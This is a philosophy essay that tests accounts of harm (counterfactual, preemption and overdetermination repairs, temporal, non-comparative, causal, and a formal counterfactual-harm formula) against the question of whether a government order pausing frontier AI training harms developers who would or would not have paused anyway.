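Philosophers often discuss this problem through an example in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman's decision to keep them harmed Robin. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

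Feit (2017), in *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, accepts that Batman's decision is a harm, which he calls a preventive harm, and tries to explain why it doesn't look like one. Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, separates the existence of a harm from responsibility for it. He thinks that Robin suffers a harm but that Batman doesn't harm him, because Batman is passive and breaks no obligation.

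Carlson and colleagues object that if Batman's decision is a harm to Robin, then Batman harmed Robin by making it, just as someone who performs a kick has kicked. They also suspect that many people would still deny that the decision harmed Robin even after accepting that Batman did not harm him. This seems right, so a supporter of the counterfactual account probably has to follow Feit and accept the odd conclusion.

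Still, the account doesn't count every missing benefit as a harm. Suppose Clark considers giving Jimmy $50 and decides against it. If he hadn't made that decision, he might have forgotten about the money, and Jimmy would have been no better off. Similarly, a regulator that considers subsidizing a developer and decides not to may not have harmed the developer.

A pause order is unlike Batman's decision. It is more like a variant in which Batman has left the clubs on Robin's doorstep and the Joker takes them before Robin opens the door. Robin never held the clubs, but few people would say that the Joker merely failed to benefit him. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would have happened if the person who acted had been asleep instead. If the regulator had slept through the year, the developer would have trained its model with its own staff and computers, whereas a developer hoping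 for a subsidy would have received nothing.

This test is less helpful where the law already requires permission. Suppose a country bans frontier training without a license, and a regulator then refuses to issue one. The developer would also have had no license if the regulator had done nothing, so the refusal looks like a withheld benefit. But the developer is just as unable to train as it would be under a pause order, and a state shouldn't be able to turn a harm into a withheld benefit by passing a ban first and refusing exemptions later. In such cases, the test should consider what would have happened without both the ban and the refusal.

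Readers of Bostrom's paper have had the same argument about whether a pause that delays a cure harms the patients who die in the meantime. One side compares the government to a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient's life. The other side says that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people the scientist's discoveries would have saved. It argues that those people had no right to the discoveries and can't sue, and that most people would say the disease killed them. The first side can reply that whether the patients could sue has no bearing on whether their deaths are a harm.

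A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, so the gun matters less than it seems to. The more defensible version of the second position is that the patients are harmed but the disease is responsible. This is close to Klocksiem's view of Robin and has some of the same problems.

But this dispute is about the patients. The developer is like the surgeon or the scientist who is forced to stop, and even those who deny that a forced retirement harms future patients accept that it harms the scientist. So the idea that a pause only withholds a benefit is much weaker when applied to the developer than to its potential customers. On the counterfactual account, though, the scientist's loss depends on his plans. He loses ten years of work if he would have worked for another ten years, but hardly any if he was going to retire that Friday.

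It is also unclear how much a harm of this kind should count against an order. According to the University at Buffalo's summary, Feit thinks our reasons not to harm people are fairly weak in themselves and are strong only when those people have a legitimate interest in how we behave. This lets him say that Batman can harm Robin without doing anything seriously wrong. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) disputes this defense, and Carlson argues that the counterfactual account is incompatible with the importance harm is supposed to have in moral reasoning. If Feit is right, an unwilling developer that proves it lost 10 points still has to show that it had a legitimate interest in being left to train.

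## When the developer would have paused anyway

When a pause order arrives, a developer that would have paused anyway may have already stopped, be about to stop, or have planned a shorter pause than the order requires. We can compare these cases using an order that forbids one developer from doing frontier training before 1 October while its rivals continue. In the earlier scoring, if we ignore accidents, pausing alone for six months lowers the developer's score from 100 to 70. We assume that the score falls by 5 points each month.

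Suppose the developer stopped on 1 April, as its board had decided, and planned to start again on 1 October. The order arrives on 15 April, when the computers are already idle. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, meaning that two causes are present and each is enough to produce the same result.

Now suppose the order arrives on 25 March and takes effect on 1 April. The directors were going to meet on 28 March and vote for a pause with the same dates, but they now see no point and cancel the meeting. This is *preemption*, in which one event causes what another would otherwise have caused.

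On the counterfactual account, the order harms neither developer, because each would have lost the same 30 points without it.

A developer that would have paused from 1 April to 1 June anyway counts as unwilling for the remaining four months of the order, so it loses 20. The real loss could be larger, because researchers who would have waited until June may have left by October.

A judge should also ask why the developer meant to pause. If it stopped in April because newspapers had reported that an order was coming, the order partly caused its decision. Comparing what happened with a case where only the formal letter is missing would make the order look harmless, because the developer would still have paused. The comparison should also remove the announcement, which would show that the developer was unwilling and had obeyed early.

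### What a redundant order still takes

Suppose a woman has arranged for her hairdresser to shave her head for charity on Saturday, and on Friday night her brother shaves it while she sleeps. She would have been bald by Sunday anyway, but her sponsors may now refuse to pay, she can no longer back out, and she had no say in who shaved it. Similarly, a developer ordered to pause when it would have done so anyway can lose the rewards of pausing voluntarily, the option to change its mind, and control over how the pause is carried out. On the counterfactual account, these losses can be harms even though the halt itself is not.

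The option to resume is worth something even to a developer that doesn't expect to use it. Say there is a 10% chance that the developer would have changed its mind after three months, perhaps because tests showed its next model to be safer than it had feared. Resuming then would have saved 15 points, so the option is worth an expected 1.5. The order costs the company those 15 points only in the one case in ten where it would have resumed. A shareholder who sells early in the halt may lose a little in every case, because the market price reflects the value of the option. The developer also loses a bargaining chip, since it can no longer offer to stay paused on condition that a rival stops too. (Whether losing an option that one would never have used makes one less free is a separate question.)

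A forced pause can also deprive a developer of credit for voluntary restraint. Because pausing alone is expensive, it convincingly shows recruits, customers and officials that a company takes the danger seriously. Obeying an order doesn't show this, because the law punishes those who disobey. The developer that stopped on 1 April at least has a public record of going first. The one whose directors cancelled their meeting can only say what they were about to do, and any other developer could say the same. So a developer can lose more from preemption than from overdetermination, even when the two halts are identical.

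A developer that pauses voluntarily also controls the terms. It decides what counts as training, which exceptions to allow and who checks compliance. It might stop new training runs but keep fine-tuning its existing models (training them further on a smaller amount of data) to make them safer. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop that fine-tuning too. A developer that misunderstands what an order covers could also face a large fine, whereas one that misreads its own policy usually owes nothing. These losses shrink as the regulator's terms get closer to the developer's own plan.

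These losses might be small compared with 30 points. To claim all 30, a developer has to argue that the counterfactual account is wrong about the halt. Many philosophers do think the account is wrong in cases where one cause replaces another.

### The man who would have done worse

The standard example comes from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. In the original, which Immerman quotes in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, the basketball coach Bobby Knight seizes a philosopher by the neck, partly crushing her windpipe and permanently damaging her voice. Later versions call the philosopher Phil and specify that Knight would have dismembered Phil if he had not applied what he learned in the anger management classes he has been taking.

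Phil is better off than he would have been if Knight had not choked him, because Knight would otherwise have done something worse to him. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the choking did not harm Phil and even benefited him. Almost everyone finds this absurd. Ben Bradley objects that, on this account, people could make their violence benefit their victims just by becoming the kind of person who would otherwise have done something much worse. He concludes that moral theory should stop using the idea of harm.

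Norcross concludes that whether an act harms someone depends on which alternative the conversation makes it appropriate to compare the act with, and that harm is no use as a basic idea in ethics. On his view, "the order harmed the developer" might be true at a shareholders' meeting while everyone is thinking about the model that never got trained, and false an hour later when they discuss the board's own plans to pause. This makes his view hard to apply for a judge, who has to give one answer. *Some Acts Really Harm* rejects it and defends the standard account, on which an act can harm someone whatever the people discussing it have in mind.

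Even if Knight can't excuse choking Phil by pointing to what would have happened otherwise, it doesn't follow that the regulator can't excuse the halt by saying the developer would have stopped anyway. Knight was responsible for both the choking and the worse alternative, and Phil would have been fine if Knight had left him alone. The regulator was responsible only for the order. Without it, the developer would have been just as idle, because its own board would have stopped the work.

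The lawyer could reply that the counterfactual account has a general defect, which Knight merely illustrates, and that on a better account both cases would involve harm. Whether they would depends on how the account is repaired. Several philosophers have proposed repairs, mostly to handle cases involving violent people.

### Comparing the order with leaving the developer alone

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, distinguishes overall harm from harm in one respect. Surgery harms a patient in one respect, by cutting her open, but may benefit her overall. Hanna thinks that if Batman dies of a heart attack moments before a flaming cannonball would have killed him, the heart attack harms him in some respects but not overall, unless it hurts more than the cannonball would have.

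That doesn't deal with Knight, who seems to harm Phil overall. Hanna therefore changes the comparison for free acts. An agent's free act harms someone overall if that person would have been better off had the agent not freely done anything of that type, where the agent's most fundamental intention determines the type. Knight's most fundamental intention is to hurt Phil, so we should compare the choking with Knight not trying to hurt Phil at all. Phil is much worse off on that comparison.

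Hanna's rule depends on the freedom of the person who does the harm. Hanna changes the comparison because Knight could have refrained. If Knight had lost control of himself and could avoid dismembering Phil only by choking him, Hanna thinks the choking would have benefited Phil overall. The rule does not depend on how free the victim was, so a developer can't cite Hanna to show that an order harms it by removing a choice. Hanna also says that when one person's free act preempts another person's, the verdict should be the same as for Batman's heart attack.

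Hanna's rule therefore doesn't help the developer that would have paused anyway. The regulator acted freely and intended to stop frontier training. If it hadn't tried to do so at all, the developer would still have paused and scored 70, so under this rule the order does no overall harm.

The rule does help the unwilling developer when the regulator would otherwise have imposed a harsher order. In the earlier case, the alternative was a nine-month halt that would have left this developer at 55, so the ordinary account can treat the six-month order as a benefit. Hanna compares the order with no halt of any kind and finds a harm of 30. That seems right, because a regulator shouldn't be able to make an order count as a benefit by drafting a harsher one.

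de Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, objects that Hanna mixes up harming with being to blame, since whether Knight could have stopped himself bears on his guilt and not on Phil's windpipe. This seems a little unfair, because people also act freely when they do nothing wrong, as surgeons do. Her better objection is a case in which nobody attacks anyone. The philosopher trips over Knight's book and ruins her windpipe, and if she had not tripped, a runaway lawnmower would have dismembered her. The injury and the alternative are the same as before, but Hanna's rule for free acts doesn't apply, so his account implies that the fall did her no overall harm. If the choking was a harm because of what it did to the windpipe, the fall should be one too.

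She also argues that Hanna introduced the special rule only to deal with Knight. The nine-month order suggests that the rule has other uses. Still, the lawnmower example shows that Hanna's repair leaves part of the problem unsolved.

Immerman offers a simpler rule, that you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have gone about his business, so the choking harms him. This rule doesn't depend on anyone's fundamental intention, whereas Hanna's does and can give the wrong answer as a result. Suppose a regulator pauses a developer's frontier training. Had it not been trying to stop such training, it would have been trying to strengthen the army, and would have seized the developer's computers for military use. Under Hanna's rule, we compare the pause with the seizure, so the pause may count as harmless, while under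 Immerman's we compare it with the regulator leaving the developer alone.

That comparison again gives 70 and 70 for the developer who would have paused anyway. Immerman accepts the same result in a much harder case. Two rival gangs each send a killer after a politician called Paul. One of them kills Paul, knowing that the other would otherwise have done it. Immerman's rule implies that the killing did not harm Paul, since he would have died even if this killer had done nothing. Immerman admits that this may seem wrong at first, but compares it to pushing someone out of one car's path and accidentally into another's. The push doesn't seem to harm the person, who was about to die anyway.

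The verdict about Paul is hard to accept partly because two people wanted him dead and he wanted to live. We can say that a pause order did not harm a developer whose board had already voted to stop without accepting a verdict like that.

*Against the Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm* (2023) replies that Immerman's rule handles some cases better than the ordinary account but fails in similar cases that the ordinary account handles without trouble. The rule also has a problem when an agent does two things at once. Suppose the regulator issues a redundant pause order and, on the same day, fines the developer for an unrelated privacy breach. The developer is worse off than if the regulator had done nothing, so the rule implies that the order harmed it, although all the damage came from the fine. Likewise, a tax credit issued on the same day could make a very costly order count as harmless.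 Anyone who uses the rule in a real dispute will have to separate the order from everything else the state did to the developer at the time, which means going back to asking what would have happened without the order.

In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme criticizes the ordinary account for treating every comparison as equally relevant. In one of his cases, Jill punches Jack, a film star, and ruins his career. She could easily have left him alone, but if she had not punched him, she would have shot him dead. On his view, the relevant comparison is between attacking Jack and not attacking him, rather than between punching and shooting him. Thieme divides the outcomes an agent could bring about into two groups, according to whether they are close enough to the best one to be worth wanting for the person affected. An act harms that person if it settles that they get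 an outcome from the worse group.

The unwilling developer scores 100 if the regulator does nothing, 70 if it orders a six-month pause and 55 if it orders a nine-month pause. Going by the scores alone, the six-month order harms this developer, because 70 is nearer the worst outcome than the best. The already-pausing developer scores 70 whether the regulator does nothing or orders six months. If those are the regulator's only options, the order is neutral, because Thieme counts every act as neutral when all the available outcomes leave someone equally well off.

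The result changes if the regulator could also have ordered nine months. Doing nothing and ordering six months would each give the developer a score of 70, while ordering nine months would give it 55. The first two options put the developer in the better group, so by Thieme's definition the redundant order seems to benefit it. Regulators can usually do something harsher than what they did, so this could happen often. The benefit is strange, but it gives the developer no ground for claiming a harm. Thieme may no longer think this repair is enough, since he argues in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2025) that no version of the counterfactual account deals adequately with cases like these.

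### Counting the order and the board's decision together

Another possible repair is Feit's suggestion that several events can harm someone together. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, explain the idea with an example in which two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would kill him. The victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, so neither shot harms him by itself. But he would have lived if neither had fired, so the two shots together harm him.

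Feit needs to exclude irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing nearby. In the simplest version, a group of events harms someone if they would have been better off had none of the events occurred, and the same isn't true of any smaller group within it. The two shots pass this test, but adding the blackbird's song makes the group fail, because the two shots are a smaller group whose absence would have left the victim better off. Feit also counts any combination of groups that pass. If three people shoot and any two bullets would kill, each pair of shots harms the victim, and so do all three together.

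Under this repair, the overdetermined pause does count as a harm. The developer would have trained and scored 100 if there had been neither the order nor the board's decision. It scores 70 with both, and would still score 70 if only one were removed. The order and the decision therefore together harm the developer by 30 points.

But the developer made one of those two decisions. Plural harm is useful against the gunmen because each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, and without the idea of plural harm, nobody's act would account for the death. The developer's loss can be explained without it. If the order had never come, the developer would have lost the same 30 points through its board's decision, and nobody would have looked for someone else to blame. So on Feit's account there is still a harm when the back-up is the developer's own choice, but the developer can't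 use that account against the regulator as the victim's family could use it against either gunman.

Preemption is more awkward for the account, which covers only events that actually happened. The directors cancelled their meeting and never voted, so the group has to include something other than the vote, perhaps the safety team's memo that had persuaded them. The memo and the order would then harm the company together, which seems odd, since nobody acted on the memo.

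Carlson and colleagues make a similar objection using the case of a gunman who shoots a victim who is already dead. He would have killed the victim if the first gunman had not, so on this account his shot belongs to the harmful group, although it did nothing to the victim. The same would be true of the board's vote on 28 March if the board had held it without knowing about the order. If an event can belong to a harmful group without having any effect, membership in the group is a poor test of whether the event itself does harm.

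Their most serious objection involves a man who takes two painkillers. Either would have cured his headache, but the two together also give him heartburn. He would have been better off taking only one, so each pill harms him. By Feit's rule for combinations, the two pills also harm him together. But without both he would still have the headache, which is worse than heartburn, so the two pills together benefit him. The same events can't both harm and benefit someone overall.

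A redundant order could have this structure once we consider accidents again. Suppose that pausing benefits the developer by avoiding a likely disaster, but that it must pay for two sets of audits if it has both an order and its own plan to pause. Without one of them, the developer would save the cost of one set of audits, but without both it would suffer the disaster. Feit's account implies that the order and the plan together harm the developer and also benefit it. *Over-determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* recommends giving up the idea of plural harm altogether, on the ground that harming someone has to make a difference for the worse and these groups don't.

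### Whether it matters that the choice was the developer's own

Hanna, Immerman and Thieme all look at what the regulator did and could have done. They would give the same verdict if a court order or a power cut, rather than the developer's own board, would have stopped development anyway. The developer's choice to stop does seem to matter, but none of them explains why it should.

In one hypothetical robbery, a mugger takes $500 from a man on his way to a casino, where he would have lost it all by midnight. In another, a thief steals $500 from a woman on her way to a food bank, then regrets it and puts the money in that food bank's collection box. Without the robbery, each victim would still have ended the day $500 poorer through their own choice. Most people would say that the mugger cost the man $500. It is much harder to say that the thief cost the woman $500, although he certainly wronged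 her, because she had already chosen to part with the money, whereas the man had chosen to bet his and hoped to win.

A board that votes to stop training is in the woman's position, because it chose the halt and its foreseeable losses. A developer could also be in the man's position. Suppose it had spent its budget on a new kind of chip that turned out to be faulty, so it couldn't have trained anything until October. An order to pause in April would be just as redundant, but this developer never chose to be idle. If the mugger harmed the man, perhaps the order harmed this developer, and an account based only on what would have happened otherwise won't include that harm.

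De Villiers-Botha's own view might explain the difference. She thinks we judge harm mainly by how an event affects someone's well-being, rather than by what would otherwise have happened. Batman's heart attack harms him because dying is bad for him, whether or not a cannonball would have killed him anyway. But if he had been in agony and preferred to die, she allows that his death might not be a harm, because of the state he was in. On this view, a developer's decision to pause is relevant as evidence about whether pausing was good for it.

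That evidence can point either way. A board might pause because it fears an accident that would ruin the company, in which case the order gives the developer something it had good reason to want. Or it might pause purely for the public's sake, knowing that its shareholders will lose by it. Someone who agrees with de Villiers-Botha could then say that the halt is bad for the developer whoever imposes it, so the order harms the developer even though it would have paused anyway. They would also have to say that the board was about to do the same harm to its own company and thought it worth doing.

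Thieme (2025), in *Actualism and Joint Harm*, argues that when we judge an agent's act, we shouldn't hold fixed what else that agent would freely choose to do. On this view, what Knight would have done next doesn't excuse him. Someone might extend the view to the developer's choices and argue that the order harmed the developer, because we shouldn't hold fixed the board's decision to pause either. Without the order, the developer could have trained, and training would have left it 30 points better off.

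This extension would find far too many harms. It would imply that a man who padlocks a gym for the weekend harms every member by depriving them of exercise they could have taken, even those who wouldn't have gone. Knight's other choices shouldn't count in his favor, because they were his own and he could have made better ones. But holding the board's decision fixed doesn't excuse the regulator for anything the regulator would have done. It assumes only that the developer would have paused as it said it would.

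## What other accounts of harm say about the same order

The repaired versions of the counterfactual account all compare how well off the developer is with how well off it could have been. Some philosophers drop that comparison or use a different baseline, which matters most for a developer that loses only growth.

Suppose a company has sales of $20 billion a year when it receives a six-month pause order. A year later its sales are still $20 billion, but without the order they would have been $30 billion. On the counterfactual account, the order harmed the company's owners, even though sales did not fall and nobody connected with the company is in distress.

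### Worse off than before

On the temporal account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they were before it. The company's sales never fell, so the order did no harm as measured by sales. Immerman writes in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* that perhaps the biggest attraction of this account is that it needs no claims about what would have happened otherwise. An auditor could compare two years' financial statements without asking whether the board had planned to pause.

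This account can go wrong because other things happen between one year and the next. In one of Immerman's cases, a treatment slows the progress of a patient's disease. The patient is still worse off after the treatment than before it, so the account implies that the treatment harmed him. A pause that protected a company from the worst of a recession would count as a harm for the same reason. Immerman concludes that a good comparison holds outside factors constant, as medical researchers do when they compare treated patients with untreated ones.

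The account can also miss harms. Northcott (2015) points out in *Harm and Causation* that someone who prevents a surgeon from curing your blindness harms you, although you see no worse than before. A start-up that loses money every month and is weeks from finishing its first saleable model would be in a similar position if an order stopped it.

Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the comparison with the past by separating whether someone is in a harmed state from whether someone else harmed them. The patient suffers harm because his health gets worse, but it doesn't follow that the doctor harmed him. This seems right, but it makes the temporal account less useful to a judge, who wants to know what the order did.

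Suppose each of the three developers scores 85 on the day the order arrives. If the order binds everyone, each scores 90 a year later, and on this account none has been harmed. If it binds only one developer, that developer falls to 70 and is harmed. Whether a developer would have paused anyway makes no difference in either case.

An order that only stops growth can harm shareholders even on the temporal account, if we measure their wealth rather than the company's sales. A share price already includes the growth that buyers expect. The investor who bought a share at $83 and saw it fall to $70 was worse off than before as soon as the price fell, although the company hadn't lost any sales. Unruh allows for something similar when she notes that, on some views of welfare, holding a winning lottery ticket is a benefit even before the draw.

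### Badly off

On non-comparative accounts, someone suffers harm if they are badly off, regardless of how they were before or how they would otherwise have been. This explains why a person born with a painful condition suffers harm even though they have never been better off, a case that the temporal account gets wrong.

Elizabeth Harman's version began as a list of harms that included pain, early death and bodily damage, and she later proposed that they all involve being caused to be in a bad state. On this view, the company with flat sales can't complain of harm, and couldn't even if its sales fell to $15 billion, as long as its owners and staff were still comfortable. Seana Shiffrin criticizes comparative accounts for treating a billionaire's accidental loss of a thousand dollars as a harm. But Unruh describes a brilliant professor who takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points. She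 seems to have been harmed, even though she is still very intelligent and so isn't badly off.

Shiffrin thinks harm involves a serious conflict between a person's will and their experience or circumstances. The unwilling developer fits this definition because its directors wanted to train and can't. The already-pausing developer's directors wanted to stop, so the halt doesn't harm them. The conditional developer's directors wanted to stop if their rivals did, so a general order gives them what they wanted, but an order that binds only their company doesn't.

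Ben Bradley objects that people can rationally will their own harm. A board might vote for a pause that it expects to ruin the company, because it thinks the danger to the public is worse. If the pause does ruin the company, it is odd to say that the owners suffered no harm just because their directors wanted it.

In *Harm as negative prudential value*, De Villiers-Botha similarly defines harm as what is bad for someone from their own perspective. She doesn't require rational will, because mice try to avoid being eaten and that is enough to show that being eaten is bad for them. In one of her examples, a meal harms a vegan who enjoys it without knowing that it contains animal products. A surgeon doesn't harm a patient who has consented to an operation for its benefits, but would harm him by operating against his will.

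This view gives the same verdicts on the halt as Shiffrin's definition. But a director who values pausing may still hate being ordered to pause, and on this view the compulsion could harm her even though the halt doesn't. De Villiers-Botha thinks a toaster can be damaged but not harmed, because nothing matters to it. If companies have no well-being, they too can be damaged but not harmed, and we have to ask about the perspectives of their owners and staff, which will often conflict.

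### Bankruptcy and the hybrid account

On Unruh's hybrid account, someone suffers harm if they are badly off or if their well-being is lower than before. The professor suffers harm because she has lost something, and the person born in pain suffers harm because pain is bad.

The hardest cases for Unruh are the ones most like the company with flat sales. In one, Ann prevents Bob from buying a lottery ticket that would have won. Bob is neither badly off nor worse off than before, so Unruh concludes that he suffers no harm, although Ann may have acted objectionably by preventing a benefit. In another, Dora drinks a potion that will improve her athletic ability, and Eric gives her a second potion that stops the first from working. Unruh thinks whether Eric harms Dora depends on whether drinking the first potion had already made her better off. A developer with a half-finished training run could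 argue that it was already better off because it had paid for the run and could perhaps have borrowed against it, so stopping the run took away something it had. A developer that had only planned a run is more like Bob.

Now suppose that the order bankrupts the company. Its owners and staff are worse off than before, so they are harmed on the temporal and hybrid accounts. An engineer who loses her job, her savings and her visa may well be harmed on Harman's account too, because she may be left badly off. A pension fund that had put a thousandth of its money into the company isn't badly off, so it isn't harmed on that account.

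It also makes the harm last longer. Unruh suggests, as a rough measure, multiplying the well-being lost by how long the loss lasts. By that measure, a loss of 30 points is a harm of 30 if it lasts one year and 300 if it lasts ten.

Even if the already-pausing developer's own pause would have bankrupted it without the order, its engineer suffers the same harm. But to decide whether the order harmed her, we need an account of harming, which the hybrid account doesn't provide.

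### Setbacks and causes

The philosopher Joel Feinberg described harm as a setback to someone's interests, where people have an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose by how it goes. This account suits a dispute over a pause order because each party must identify the interest that the order set back. The unwilling developer can name its interest in the training run. The already-pausing developer had given up that run by choice, and a general order protects its interest in keeping up with its rivals. A general order also serves the conditional developer's interest in pausing without falling behind, although it may set back that developer's interest in growth.

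The idea is weak because a "setback" must itself be measured against something. If the company with flat sales had an interest in growing, the order set that interest back compared with the growth it would have had, but not with the year before. Unruh lists Feinberg among the defenders of the counterfactual comparison. On that reading, Feinberg's account differs from the counterfactual one mainly in looking at interests one at a time.

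Causal accounts replace "would have been better off" with "caused to be worse off". They handle preemption well, because an event can cause a loss that something else would otherwise have caused. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) defends a version with a historical baseline, on which an event harms someone if it causes them to be worse off than before. This version handles the recession case, because the recession, not the order, caused the fall in sales. The company with flat sales is unharmed. But if an order binds only one developer and that developer's score falls from 85 to 70, the order harms the developer, even if it only preempted a vote to pause.

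Immerman rejects this kind of account because of a case in which he pushes you out of the path of a car and you skin your knee. The push makes you worse off than before, but he thinks it benefits you overall because it saves your life. Zhou defines harm in some respect rather than harm overall, so he can agree that the push harmed your knee and was good for you on balance. A developer that proves harm in Zhou's sense may still have gained from the order overall.

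Northcott keeps the counterfactual comparison but requires a specified alternative. An event harms someone if that event, rather than the alternative, causes a worse outcome instead of a better one. "The order harmed the developer" is therefore incomplete until we say whether the alternative is no order or a shorter one. This resembles Norcross's view that the answer depends on the conversation, but a judge could use it more easily because Northcott thinks the answer is objective once the alternative is fixed. Northcott also thinks we have to specify the period. He makes this point in reply to the philosopher Matthew Hanser, who objects with the case of the hero of *The Six Million Dollar Man*, whose legs are shattered in an accident and replaced with better ones. On Northcott's view, the accident harms the hero if we ask about the weeks after it and benefits him if we ask about later years.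 An order might likewise harm a developer this year and benefit it over five years.

### A formula for harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the counterfactual account into a formula that AI systems could use when making decisions for people. It starts with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while the second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But half of those killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while the first harms nobody.

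To calculate harm, we choose a *default action* to compare with what the agent did. Leaving out background conditions, the formula is:

*h*(*a*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*y′* | *a*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *y*)}

Here *a* is the action the agent took, *y* is what happened, *ā* is the default action, *y′* is an outcome the default might have led to, and *U* is how good an outcome is for the person affected. For each *y′*, we work out how much better off the person would have been, counting zero if they would have been worse off. We then multiply by the probability of *y′*, given what happened, and add up the results. The formula for benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. The expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the change in expected utility.

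Using the earlier figures and "no order" as the default, the general order leaves the unwilling developer 10 points worse off in 80% of cases and 90 points better off in the 20% in which it prevents an accident. Its expected harm is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and its expected benefit is 0.2 × 90 = 18. The net gain is 10, as before, but this calculation shows that it includes a harm.

This matters to a regulator that thinks doing harm is worse than failing to do good. Richens and colleagues represent that view by subtracting an extra λ times the harm. The order is still good for the unwilling developer if 18 is greater than 8(1 + λ), which means λ must be below 1.25. A regulator that gave harms three times the weight of benefits could not justify the order as for this developer's own good, but could still justify it as protecting the public.

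If a pause ends without an accident, we can rule out the 5% of cases in which an accident would have happened even with the pause. The probability that the order prevented an accident then rises from 20% to about 21%, and the unwilling developer's expected harm under the formula falls from 8 to 7.9.

The default could also be the order that a competent regulator would have made. Suppose this regulator would have seen that three months was long enough for the necessary safety work. A three-month general pause would then have reduced the probability of an accident as much as the actual order did, and the unwilling developer would have lost 5 points rather than 10. Compared with that default, the actual order does the developer 5 points of harm in every case and no good.

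The already-pausing developer would have stayed idle for another three months after its rivals resumed, losing 5 points a month. Under the longer order, it avoids that 15-point loss but loses 5 points, so it gains 10 overall. The table assumes that the conditional developer's rivals would have trained whenever the law allowed.

| Developer | Default: no order | Default: three-month order | Default: same six-month order |
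|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Harm 8, benefit 18 | Harm 5, benefit 0 | Harm 0, benefit 0 |
| Already pausing | Harm 0, benefit 35 | Harm 0, benefit 10 | Harm 0, benefit 0 |
| Conditional | Harm 8, benefit 18 | Harm 5, benefit 0 | Harm 0, benefit 0 |

### Choosing the default

Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing a default, because they think the default is part of the question being asked. They discuss a doctor who follows the standard guidelines and gives a patient a treatment that causes a fatal allergic reaction. If the default is the standard treatment, the doctor did no harm. They think "no treatment" is the better default in this case, because we are asking what the treatment did rather than whether the doctor did her job.

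For the same reason, the order a competent regulator would have made seems to be the wrong default for deciding whether a pause harmed a developer. If the actual order was the same as the competent one, the formula gives a harm of zero even if the order bankrupted the company. Immerman argues that a baseline should be neutral, neither helping nor harming the person. A competent order isn't neutral, because it might be justified and still do a lot of harm. It is a good default for measuring how much harm the regulator's mistakes did.

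Using "no order" as the default has a drawback too. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern point out in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) that if we always compare what a doctor does with no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Similarly, a regulator that never did anything would never harm anyone, even people killed in an accident it could easily have prevented. That is a good reason not to use this default when judging a regulator's failure to act, but we can still use it to work out what an order did to a developer.

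### Holding the cancelled vote fixed

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by the same three authors, uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An event harms someone if the outcome is worse for them than the default level and the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, we may remove the event while holding other facts as they actually were. In the case of Batman and the cannonball, we can remove the heart attack and hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him. He then survives, so the heart attack caused his death.

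This definition gives a different answer about the developer whose directors cancelled their meeting when the order arrived on 25 March. That order bound only this developer and left it at 70. Remove the order, hold fixed that the board never voted, and the developer trains and scores 100. So the order caused the loss. In *Quantifying Harm*, the amount of harm is the default level or the better outcome, whichever is lower, minus the actual outcome. With a default of 100, that is 30 points. The basic formula in *Counterfactual harm* gives zero, because without the order the board would have voted to pause. (Richens and colleagues also have a version that can ignore the order's effect on the board, and it would give 30.)

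The verdict changes if the developer stopped on 1 April and the order came on 15 April. Without the order, the board's decision would still have kept the computers idle. The order and the decision together caused the loss, but the order alone did not. An order that arrives three days before the vote therefore does 30 points of harm, while one that arrives two weeks after the developer stopped does none. It is hard to see why the developer's complaint should depend so heavily on the date when its board wanted the same pause in both cases.

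Richens and colleagues criticize the definition with a case about a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot him if his officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the sniper waiting for a rescue never fired, the officer's decision caused the death, so by this definition the officer harmed him. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did, so Richens and colleagues conclude that causing a bad outcome isn't enough for harm. The same objection seems to apply to the order. Holding the cancelled vote fixed means imagining a board that receives no order but still doesn't vote for the pause it wanted. That comparison may help identify what stopped the developer, but it doesn't show how much worse off the order made it.

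The default level raises a further problem. Beckers and colleagues compare a waiter in the United States, who can expect a tip, with one in a European country where people don't usually tip. A customer who leaves nothing harms only the American waiter. By analogy, the default is 100 if a developer can expect to train without interruption, and lower if it can't. They see this flexibility as an advantage because it lets people see exactly what they disagree about. But deciding what a developer can expect comes close to deciding what it has a claim to, which is a question about wronging.

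### Where the verdicts differ

The next table applies the accounts to a general six-month order. We assume that there would have been no accident with or without the order, and that the conditional developer's rivals would have trained if there had been no order. We use the developers' scores rather than share prices, and each developer's score goes from 85 to 90.

| Account | Unwilling | Already pausing | Conditional |
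|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, compared with no order | Harm of 10 | Benefit of 20 | Harm of 10 |
| Counterfactual, compared with a three-month order | Harm of 5 | Benefit of 10 | Harm of 5 |
| Temporal | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Non-comparative, bad state | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Non-comparative, against one's will | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Hybrid | No harm | No harm | No harm |
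| Setback to interests | Harm | No harm | Depends on the interest |
| Causal, compared with the past | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Causal, with a default level of 100 | Harm of 10 | Harm of 10 if the order preempted its vote | Harm of 10 |

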